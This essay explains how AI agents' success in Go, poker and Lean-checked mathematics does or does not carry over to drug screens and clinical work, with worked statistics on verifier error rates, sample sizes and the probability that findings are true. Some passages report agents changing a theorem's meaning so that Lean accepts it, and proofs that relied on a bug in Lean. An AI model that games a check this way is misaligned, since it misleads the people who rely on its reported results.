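# Carrying AI agents' results from games to domains with noisy feedback and costly errors

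## How games differ from domains with noisy feedback and costly errors

An AI agent is a program that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. An agent beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Researchers and companies now want agents to find drugs, design materials and advise doctors. In those fields, feedback on whether an action worked comes late, costs money and is sometimes wrong, and acting on wrong feedback may hurt a patient. To decide how far to trust an agent in a laboratory or a hospital, people therefore need to know how much of agents' earlier success depended on the feedback they received.

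### One game of Go and one drug screen

White (2025), in *Training scientific research agents*, a talk from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, distinguishes an agent from its environment. The agent is trained and makes decisions. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. It isn't trained, but it has tools and a state, which is the situation at a given moment. In Go, the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent, and the state is the position of the stones.

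In a search for a new antibiotic, by comparison, the agent picks a few hundred compounds from a library of many thousands. A robot puts each compound into its own small well with live bacteria, and after a night in the incubator an instrument measures how cloudy each well has become. Bacteria cloud the liquid as they multiply, so a clear well suggests that the compound stopped them. The agent's environment includes the compounds, the bacteria, the robot and the instrument. AI already does part of this job. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes how Regina Barzilay's team at MIT used a neural network in 2019 to pick a molecule from a vast digital library within hours. The molecule, an abandoned diabetes treatment, turned out to be a potent antibiotic.

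The reward is the score an agent receives for its actions. Developers use it to train the agent, choose among its attempts or evaluate it. The check, or verifier, is the procedure that decides whether an output counts as correct. In Go, the check is the rule for scoring the final board. In the screen, it is the cloudiness reading and the team's threshold for calling a well clear.

The result of a Go game is a much better measure of success than the result of an antibiotic screen. The rules of Go determine who won, and winning is the player's only goal. In the screen, a clear well is weaker evidence that a compound is useful. The compound may be poisonous to all living cells, including human ones, or the robot may have failed to add any bacteria. A good compound can also look useless because it didn't dissolve. Even a perfectly accurate reading shows only how the compound affects bacteria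 in a plastic dish, while the team wants a medicine that cures people.

Games differ from domains with noisy feedback and costly errors in reward clarity, which is how closely, quickly and consistently the reward reflects what people want from the task. An environment is clean if it has exact rules, gives a correct score quickly, and allows retries without penalty.

| | One game of Go | One antibiotic screen |
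|---|---|---|
| Action | Place a stone | Pick compounds to test |
| Reward | Win or loss | Drop in bacterial growth |
| Wait for the score | Moments, when programs play each other | A night for the reading, years for a medicine |
| Price of another try | A little computing | Compounds, equipment and staff time |
| Price of a wrong conclusion | One lost game | Months of work on a useless compound, a good drug thrown away, or harm to patients in a trial |

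Many projects run a cheap check before the expensive one. In White's example, the agent is instructed to design 92 molecules that bind to PD-L1, a protein that helps some tumours escape the immune system. The agent uses existing protein models and molecular simulations, and a laboratory tests the designs afterwards. The agent's immediate feedback is then nearly as quick as a game's, but the simulation is a proxy for the result people care about.

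Transfer means that an agent's performance in one environment carries over to another. Researchers can test for it by training an agent in the first environment and scoring it in the second. The history of Go programs shows why the term should be used with some care.

### What made Go tractable

Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no program can check them all. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo dealt with this. The program first learned which moves were plausible from the games of human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, it searched only the most promising lines of play and chose the move most likely to lead to a win. In 2016, it beat the champion Lee Sae Dol.

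AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from random play, without human games. AlphaZero, given only the rules, extended the method to other two-player games, including chess and shogi (Japanese chess), in which both sides can see everything. It mastered chess within hours and then beat Stockfish, one of the best specialised chess programs of the time.

AlphaZero trains by playing itself. At every position, a neural network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search then follows the likelier moves several turns ahead and produces better move probabilities than the network did alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then plays the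 next games.

Go has everything this loop needs. The search needs the exact position that follows each move, and the rules determine it. Because the game is nothing more than its rules, a program that applies them is a perfect simulator, and a strategy that wins in simulation also wins on a real board. The final result is never wrong, so the network never learns from a wrong label. A lost game takes only a moment of computing, so the program can lose a great many.

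Slow feedback, meaning many moves between a decision and its result, was not much of an obstacle for AlphaGo. Move 37 in the second game of the Seoul match looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and its value showed only a hundred or so moves later. AlphaGo could learn to make such moves because it could play games to the end again and again. A laboratory screen that takes one night per round would need about 270 years to complete 100,000 rounds in sequence. Laboratories can test hundreds of compounds at once, which produces more data but does much less to increase the number of times an agent can look at a result, revise its approach and try again.

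AlphaZero's training method carried over from Go to chess, but the trained player did not, because DeepMind trained a new one from scratch for each game. A claim that AlphaGo's success will carry over to biology can likewise be about the method or about a particular trained system, and evidence that the method carries over is not evidence that a trained system will.

### Mathematics with a machine check

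Part of mathematics now has most of the same properties as a board game. Lean is a computer language in which a person or an AI system writes out definitions, a statement and every step of its proof. A small program at Lean's core checks whether each step follows from the ones before. It accepts the proof or returns an error, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The main difference is that there is no opponent. A Go program can practice endlessly by playing itself, which gives it an opponent of exactly its own strength, but a theorem prover needs a supply of statements to work on.

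By late 2026, AI systems had become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, as djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of these problems. Three days later, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers computed from a square grid of numbers by almost the same formula. The proofs show that the permanent, unlike the determinant, has no short calculation by additions and multiplications.

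The VP ≠ VNP proofs come with Lean versions, which in Aaronson's view give far more certainty than a mathematics journal would normally demand. Lean can also check proofs that are too long for any human referee. Alpöge's proof of a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis came with 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

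An earlier batch of results shows the value of being able to retry when failures do no harm. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results after posing about 4,000 open problems to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. More than nine in ten problems yielded nothing, but the only loss was the money spent on computing. A drug company that tested 4,000 compounds in patients to find 372 that worked would risk harming the patients who received the others.

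Of the 372 results, 42% came with complete Lean certificates. A certificate covers the proof of the statement as someone wrote it in Lean. Leech and colleagues point out that even with a certificate, people still have to confirm that this statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind.

In an essay on biology, Reis-Filho and Chang argue that AI advanced first in code, proofs and algorithms because computers can represent the objects and evaluate candidates quickly and objectively, whereas biologists can observe only part of a living system's state. Existing research agents fit this account. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found only nine systems that close the whole loop from hypothesis to test and back. Seven of them rely on a mechanical or executable check to judge results. Only one, the materials-optimisation system CAMEO, had outside confirmation by physical experiment,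 and it dates from 2020, before agents were built on large language models.

Nine systems are too few to draw firm conclusions about what is possible, and laboratories are building more. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that Eve can now identify questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes.

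### The dispute over what follows for science

Hassabis presents AlphaGo as the start of a route to scientific discovery. He reasons that if a program can search among 10^170 positions without examining them all, similar methods might work on other spaces too large to search exhaustively, such as the possible shapes of a protein. DeepMind worked on predicting protein shapes next, and its AlphaFold 2 solved the problem in 2020 after fifty years of attempts by others. The company has since released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins.

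He traces other systems back to AlphaGo. AlphaProof, its most direct descendant, combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove formal mathematical statements. AlphaEvolve searches through computer code much as AlphaGo searched through moves, and found a new way to multiply matrices. In Google's AI co-scientist, several agents debate hypotheses. It independently reached an explanation of antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and confirming by experiment.

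*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes experimental tests of the system's hypotheses about drug repurposing, new treatment targets and antimicrobial resistance. Experts stay involved throughout the workflow and can steer and refine the system's output in conversation. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that an agent can propose ideas that hold up in experiments than that it could run the research alone.

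Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, argues that many of the hardest scientific problems are fundamentally problems of search and reasoning. He says proteins suited AI because there was a vast space of possible structures, a clear and measurable goal, and many known structures to learn from. Finding a single structure in the laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold used the results of this slow feedback, which experimenters had already spent decades collecting.

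Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models highly specialised, and expects breakthroughs such as limitless clean energy to need general systems that can connect fields and help form new hypotheses. He writes that true invention would mean devising a game as deep as Go, not just finding a new strategy within it.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) are much less hopeful about current agents in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They accept that agents are useful collaborators and don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, but they argue that autonomous discovery gets harder as feedback on errors takes more time and effort to get and becomes less complete. A proof assistant responds within seconds. For a new material, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and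 somebody must interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

They add four reasons why greater scale and better software around the model won't be enough:

- People still choose the problems, and the need for a numerical score pushes them towards whatever is easy to measure. A battery researcher can ask a model for materials that conduct ions well, but has to decide first whether conductivity is what holds batteries back.
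- Published papers, from which language models learn, leave out most failures and much of the unwritten craft of the laboratory. In one earlier study, a model trained with unpublished failed syntheses picked reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did.
- Training on human preferences draws a model's answers towards consensus.
- Most scientific benchmarks score a single prediction. Few follow an investigation in which a surprising measurement ought to change the next question.

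They ran an experiment on the third of these. They gave 12 leading models from four providers the text of about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. On the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.64 between answers from different providers and 0.72 between repeated answers from the same model. Taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of one model raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. Some of this overlap is to be expected, because hypotheses that extend the same paper will share its subject. But the small gain counts against the hope that several AI systems will correct one another as rival research groups do.

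Bisht and colleagues argue that AlphaFold, the obvious example of AI's success in natural science, solved a problem that people had stated formally long before, with an unambiguous criterion of success. Kohli gives a similar explanation of why proteins suited AI. The disagreement is over how many other problems will take that form, and whether agents can learn to put them into it.

DeepMind's materials system GNoME shows how far fast computational checks can get ahead of slow physical ones. Kohli reports 2.2 million new materials, 380,000 of which the system predicted to be stable, and says that laboratories must still make and test the promising ones. Bisht and colleagues counter that other researchers had independently made only 736 of them when GNoME was published. The 736 figure is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the materials.

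The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) falls between these positions. In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The review treats this difference as work still to be done, since agents must reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Laboratories have already confirmed findings from several agents, but the evidence for a full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. The review proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while the AI system keeps reviewing the hypotheses as results come in.

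Bisht and colleagues don't rule out autonomous discovery either, and one of their remedies would make science more like Go. They want developers to train agents against scientific simulators, which can score an attempt without a laboratory. Their example of solid battery electrolytes shows what such a score could miss. A material that conducts well in simulation may conduct badly when it is made of many small grains, form unwanted compounds in the furnace, or let metal filaments grow through it in a working cell.

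## Measuring how reliable the feedback is

Before relying on an agent in a new domain, a team can measure how often the domain's feedback is wrong, how much it varies, how long it takes to arrive and how much each result costs. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, though people tend to call them all "noise".

### The ways feedback can be poor

Random variation is the scatter between repeated measurements of the same thing. Two wells with the same compound and bacteria rarely give identical readings. Averaging reduces this scatter, but only by a factor of the square root of the number of readings, so a team needs four readings to halve it and a hundred to cut it to a tenth.

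Systematic error pushes every reading in the same direction. In the antibiotic screen, a dark compound blocks light much as bacteria do, so its well looks cloudy even if the compound has killed all the bacteria. Repeating the reading would give the same wrong answer, so the team needs a different kind of measurement, such as spreading a drop from the well on a fresh plate and counting the colonies that grow.

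Delay and cost limit how much feedback an agent gets. A long delay also makes it harder to tell whether a decision caused a result. For example, a patient who starts a drug today may change doctors, diet and other medicines before anyone records the outcome.

Some environments can't be reset to try a different action from the same state. A Go program can return to the position before a losing move and play a different one, but a doctor judging a drug's effect has to compare different patients, who differ in more than the drug they took.

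Finally, the score may be only a stand-in for the goal. For example, a molecule can bind tightly to a protein in a test tube but have no effect on the disease.

| | Go | Lean proof | Unit-tested software | Binding assay | Treatment policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in the score | None | None | Little | Repeat readings differ | Similar patients fare differently on the same drug |
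| Systematic error | None | Rare bugs in Lean or the software around it | Inputs that the tests leave out | Compounds that interfere with the signal | Sicker patients get stronger drugs, which makes the drugs look harmful |
| Delay | Moments | Usually seconds or minutes | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days | Weeks to years |
| Cost of a trial | Computing | Computing | Computing | Materials, staff and instruments | A patient's treatment, and possibly their health |
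| Reset | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a sandbox | Only with a fresh sample | No |
| What the score leaves out | Nothing | Whether the statement says what its author meant | Whether the program does what users need | Whether binding helps against the disease | Effects that nobody recorded or that came too late |

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Like a game's score, test results are quick and easy to compute, but a wrong program can pass if it fails only on untested inputs. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) expect this to get worse on harder programming problems, where tests are sparse and language models increasingly write them. They warn that, in the extreme, passing the tests could become almost unrelated to whether the program works.

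### The question Lean leaves open

A Lean certificate is useful only if the statement it covers matches what people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) A plausible Lean version omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. This version is false because the empty set is compact but has no point at which a function could reach a maximum. An agent would fail to prove it, which might alert somebody to the mistake. Wrong versions that can be proved are more dangerous, because Lean accepts their proofs just as it would accept a proof of the right version.

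*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make such mistakes. Eight AI systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The paper's own agent, which could search Lean's library and read its error messages, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as having the same meaning as the original. Human reviewers read every translation that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and confirmed that real translation errors made up 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures. Access to Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in valid output, but nearly half of that gain failed the check for meaning. An agent can change the theorem while repairing a statement to get Lean to accept it.

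Statements written by people have faults too. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checkers on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their many variants. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanical demonstration of the fault, such as a counterexample. These counts can't be used as an error rate, because many variants contain the same problems. The audit also describes a bug in Lean itself. Before version 4.20.0, one command could report success without a full check by Lean's core, and at least three proofs by the system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug.

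The same question arises for open problems. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm the statement. Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis, as Terence Tao explains in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, so Aristotle had solved an easier version that follows from a known result.

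The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a simpler case. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Buzzard posed eight days before the proof's release: whether the Lean statement is faithful to the original, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not another, and whether it depends on a bug in Lean's core. Lean users completed these checks within a day. They could compare the proof with a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so they didn't have to rely on the prover's wording. An agent that writes thousands of new statements creates thousands of such questions that each take an expert's time to answer.

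### Estimating a check's errors

The most direct way to measure a check's reliability is to run it on cases with known answers. For the antibiotic screen, these could be wells with established antibiotics and wells with inert compounds, and for unit tests, correct programs and programs with planted bugs. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong cases that pass, and the false-negative rate is the share of right cases that fail.

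Youden's J combines the two rates in one number:

J = (share of right outputs that pass) − (share of wrong outputs that pass)

If 90% of right outputs pass and 20% of wrong ones do, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect check has a J of 1. At 0, right and wrong outputs are equally likely to pass, and below 0, wrong outputs are more likely to pass. Rad and colleagues use J to predict whether training with a faulty check improves a model or makes it worse.

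J is more informative than plain accuracy when most outputs are wrong. If nine in ten of an agent's ideas are bad, a check that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its J is 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends a related measure for language models that act as judges, the average of the share of right outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected. This average equals (1 + J)/2, so it is 0.85 in the earlier example, where J is 0.7.

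The number of test cases matters, especially the number of wrong ones. To estimate a false-positive rate near 20% to within five percentage points, a team needs about 250 known-wrong cases. If none of 30 known-wrong cases pass, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

Zhang and colleagues show that even a careful audit can contain few informative cases. Three reviewers, who didn't see the automatic verdicts, judged 59 of Aristotle's translations. The automatic verdict matched the majority's on 54 of them (91.5%), and 44 of the 46 translations the check accepted were right. These figures imply that it passed 44 of the 47 right translations and 2 of the 12 wrong ones, for a J of about 0.77. With only 12 wrong translations, the data are consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 5% to 45%, which makes that rate much less certain than the rate at which the check accepts right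 translations.

Repeating a measurement shows how much it varies at random, but not whether it is consistently wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a rule-based program for checking mathematical answers that was only 66.95% accurate. It failed mainly by rejecting answers that were equivalent to the reference but written in another form, and it would reject them on every run. The same study treats repeated verdicts from one language model as correlated, since the model is likely to repeat its mistakes.

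*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about reliability statistics, which measure how consistent a set of scores is. Clustered errors can even raise these statistics. People have to compare a judge's verdicts with trusted answers to measure its accuracy. One judge in the study accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present, for a J of about 0.9. Five of the 130 lines on its question-specific checklists accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Rewriting those five lines would probably help more than asking the judge for several opinions.

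Where no trusted answer exists, a team can compare independent raters. In the Lean audit, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of cases, so nobody should expect an automatic check to match any one reviewer perfectly. Agreement is weaker evidence if the raters make the same errors. Zhang and colleagues used two language models as judges, and Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Zhang and colleagues don't treat this as independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same errors.

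A check's error rates may also change when it judges a different agent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore computes both error rates separately for each pair of answering and checking models, using 413,562 verdicts by AI checkers on multiple-choice answers. Even if the error rates stay constant, a rejection is less likely to be correct as agents improve. When GPT-5.2 graded Lean translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a later review classified only 4 of its 54 rejections as translation errors. The other 50 mostly reflected the judge's weaknesses, so they would have been a poor guide to the agents' weaknesses.

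### How many trials a noisy check requires

Even with a perfect check, a success rate is uncertain until the agent has made many attempts. Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent does better than 50%, and its true success rate is 55%. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test reports a difference wrongly in 5% of cases if the true rate is 50%, and finds the difference in 80% of cases if the true rate is 55%. The number of trials is roughly

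(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference between the two success rates, 0.05, is squared in the denominator, so halving it quadruples the number of trials.

An imperfect check shrinks the visible difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship, which in the terms used here is

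observed pass rate = false-positive rate + J × true success rate

With a J of 0.5, a five-point rise in true success raises the pass rate by only 2.5 points, so the team needs about four times as many trials to detect it.

| J | Right outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | Pass rate if true success is 50% | Pass rate if true success is 55% | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 55% | 780 |
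| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 55% | 58.5% | 1,580 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 52.5% | 3,140 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 51% | 19,600 |

If each attempt at a programming task takes a second to test, 3,140 tests take less than an hour, while a clinical trial with 3,140 patients may take years. That number is for comparing one agent with a fixed benchmark. Comparing two agents with success rates of 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 trials of each, even with a perfect check.

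The table also assumes that trials are independent. Ten wells on one plate share a batch of bacteria and an incubator, so they provide less information than ten wells prepared on different days. If the correlation between wells on a plate is just 0.1, the team needs nearly twice as many wells.

A team can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate from the pass rate, by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J. This is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the check passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, a pass rate of 55% implies a true success rate of (0.55 − 0.20)/0.7, or 50%. But if it really passes 25% of wrong outputs, the true rate is about 46%. That four-point error is nearly as large as the difference the team is looking for, and the team can reduce it only by testing the check on more known-wrong cases, not by running more trials. *How to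 Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both error rates from a set of cases that people have also labelled, and criticises existing evaluations for usually omitting confidence intervals.

### Removing luck from poker results

Poker has exact rules, and programs can play it against themselves at almost no cost, but its score is noisy because a good player often loses a hand to bad cards. Measuring skill therefore takes many hands, which is expensive when the opponents are human. In one match, four professionals played 80,000 hands over thirteen days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game), which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant.

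*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) subtracts much of the luck from an agent's result. Suppose the next card has a one in four chance of helping the agent. The agent's position is roughly estimated at +300 chips if the card helps and −20 if it doesn't, which averages to +60 before the deal. If the good card comes, AIVAT adds 60 − 300 = −240 chips to the agent's result. If it doesn't, AIVAT adds 60 − (−20) = +80. An agent that wins 320 chips after the good card gets an adjusted score of 80, and one that loses 10 after a bad card gets 70. The adjustment reduces the gap between the two results from 330 chips to 10.

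The correction averages zero over many deals, since a quarter of −240 plus three quarters of +80 is 0. This holds however poor the estimates of +300 and −20 are, as long as the one-in-four probability is right. Poor estimates remove less of the luck from the results, but they don't favour either side, and a player can't gain by changing its style to suit them.

AIVAT applies the same correction to the agent's own choices. Good poker players make some decisions partly at random, such as whether to bluff, and a program can output the exact probability of each action it might have taken. Opponents also can't see the agent's cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever it held. AIVAT therefore averages the result over all the hands the agent could have had, weighted by how likely it was to have played each one that way.

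In tests between poker programs, the method cut the standard deviation of the results by about 68%, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. In a match between the program DeepStack and 33 professionals, it cut the standard deviation by 85% and the number of hands needed by a factor of 44. One of the professionals, Dmitry Lesnoy, finished ahead of DeepStack by 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 753 thousandths. After the method corrected the results, DeepStack was ahead of him by 411 thousandths, with a margin of error of 138.

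AIVAT mattered most for Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that, on chips alone, it lost by 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. With AIVAT, it won by 48 thousandths, with a standard error of 25. The match lasted 12 days, and getting the same precision from raw chips would have taken about 12 times as many hands, or five months at the same pace.

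The evidence from this match is moderate. Brown and Sandholm's one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would have given about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But in a separate experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won again, with a one-sided p-value of 0.014.

Kim and Sandholm also show how the method can go wrong. They tuned the value estimates on the Pluribus hands after seeing the results, and could then "prove", with tiny p-values, that every player had won or that every player had lost. In another run, all 14 players came out ahead by more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. The correction is guaranteed to average zero only if the evaluators fix the estimates before they see the data.

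### Why laboratories and clinics can't do the same

AIVAT compares what happened with the average of everything that could have happened, so it needs the correct probabilities, which in a card game can be calculated from the deck. If the helpful card in the example came one time in three but the evaluators assumed one in four, the correction would lower the agent's measured result by an average of about 27 chips per deal, and playing more hands would only make the wrong result look more certain.

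Even in poker, the method requires knowing how likely a player was to take each action. The professionals could not state these probabilities, so Brown and Sandholm couldn't apply it to their decisions or establish the win rates of individual humans. When Kim and Sandholm tried an earlier method that corrects only for the luck of the cards, the standard error fell only from 88 to 85, so most of the newer method's gain had come from access to Pluribus's own strategy.

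Nobody can list the probabilities that a pipette tip clogs, a batch of cells grows slowly or a patient recovers, as they could for cards drawn from a deck. Researchers can estimate these probabilities from past data, but an error in the estimates biases the correction, and they may have no way to notice it.

Researchers know the probabilities of any randomness they introduce themselves. If a computer assigns patients to two treatments at random, the two groups should be equally healthy on average, and any difference at the start is due to chance. Researchers can subtract the effect of that difference by predicting each patient's outcome, provided they fix the prediction method in advance. As in poker, a poor prediction removes less noise but doesn't favour either treatment. But the computer randomises only who gets which treatment, and whatever happens to the patients afterwards also adds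 noise. The correction can remove only the part of that noise that the prediction captured, so the trial has to be large enough to allow for the rest.

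## Setting the standard of evidence by the cost of a wrong conclusion

How sure a team must be of a finding depends on what it plans to do next. A 70% chance that a compound kills bacteria justifies spending an afternoon retesting it, but not giving it to a patient. The team can calculate the probability it needs by comparing the gain from acting on a true finding with the loss from acting on a false one.

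### When acting on a finding pays

Suppose a finding has probability p of being true. Acting on it brings a benefit B if it is true and a loss C if it is false, while doing nothing brings neither. The average result of acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive only when

p > C / (B + C)

If the loss from acting on a wrong conclusion equals the benefit from acting on a right one, the team should act when the conclusion is more than 50% likely to be right. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the probability needs to be above 90%, and if the loss is a tenth of the benefit, about 9% is enough.

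B and C have to be in the same unit, which is harder for lives than for money. They may also fall on different people. A company that earns B while patients bear C has a reason to underestimate C. The rule also uses averages, so it is too lenient where a single loss would be ruinous.

### How likely a reported finding is to be true

The probability that a statistically significant result is true depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the study's power (the share of true hypotheses it detects) and its false-positive rate. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) shows how to calculate it.

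Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, it detects 80 of the true ones. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also reports 45 of the 900 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of its 125 findings that are true, is therefore 80/125, or 64%. This is lower than the 95% people often expect, because the 5% rate is a share of the false hypotheses tested, not of the findings reported.

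The finding has a 64% chance of being correct. That is above the 50% needed when a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, but far below the 90% needed when a mistake does nine times as much harm.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a shorter way to do the calculation. A positive study multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the study's power divided by its false-positive rate. Here that ratio is 80/5 = 16, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%.

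Because this calculation uses the ratio of the two rates, a pass from one check can be stronger evidence than a pass from another with the same Youden's J. A check that passes 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, and so does one that passes 75% and 5%. If one output in ten is right, 33% of the outputs that pass the first check are right, compared with 63% for the second.

The share of tested hypotheses that are true matters even more. In an example from Ioannidis, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. With 60% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a significant result raises the probability that a link is real from about 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. Geneticists have since adopted a much stricter significance threshold, 5 in 100 million.

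This is a particular problem for agents because they can generate hypotheses with little effort. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) warns that agents can produce publishable claims from existing data faster than other scientists can verify them. If the additional hypotheses are less likely to be true than the ones a researcher would have chosen, the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are true) falls even though each test is as good as before.

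### Bias, and a dispute over the model

The 64% figure assumes that chance is the only source of error. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, which is the share of the analyses that should have come out negative that researchers instead report as positive, for example because they saw the data before choosing which patients to exclude. If that share is 10%, the agent reports 82 true findings and about 130 false ones, which lowers the positive predictive value from 64% to 39%. An agent that can try many analyses of one dataset may be open to the same bias.

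Larger studies can't remove bias. In *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, Ioannidis (2007) gives the highest probability that a positive finding is true when a study has perfect power and no chance errors. If one in ten tested hypotheses is true and bias is 10%, that probability is about 53%.

Ioannidis was replying to Goodman and Greenland (2007), *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*. They agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but said his model made it impossible for any study to provide more than modest evidence, so his conclusion was partly built into the model. Ioannidis answered that the probability of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, and that his equations work with any significance threshold. The 85% figure is for a large, well-run randomised trial of a treatment judged beforehand to have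 a 50% chance of working.

The exact p-value matters to someone judging a single result, because the 64% is an average over all results below 0.05. A study with 80% power at that threshold has about 31% power at a threshold of 0.001, so a result that passes the stricter threshold is about 97% likely to be true. But this again assumes no bias, and a biased analysis can produce a tiny p-value as easily as a moderate one.

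Another objection is that hypotheses aren't simply true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* says that Ioannidis took the assumption that they are from the interpretation of diagnostic tests, and that critics also find his other assumptions too pessimistic. A drug, for example, may have a real effect that is too small to help anyone. A team can partly deal with this by defining "true" as an effect large enough to be worth acting on.

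### What one replication adds

A positive replication of the same quality multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 16 again, from 16:9 to 256:9, which is a probability of about 97%. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, 64 of the 80 true findings pass the second study, but only about two of the 45 false ones do.

| Share of hypotheses that are true | After one positive study | After one successful replication | After two |
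|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 80% |

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, make this case for replication in general. They also cite a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

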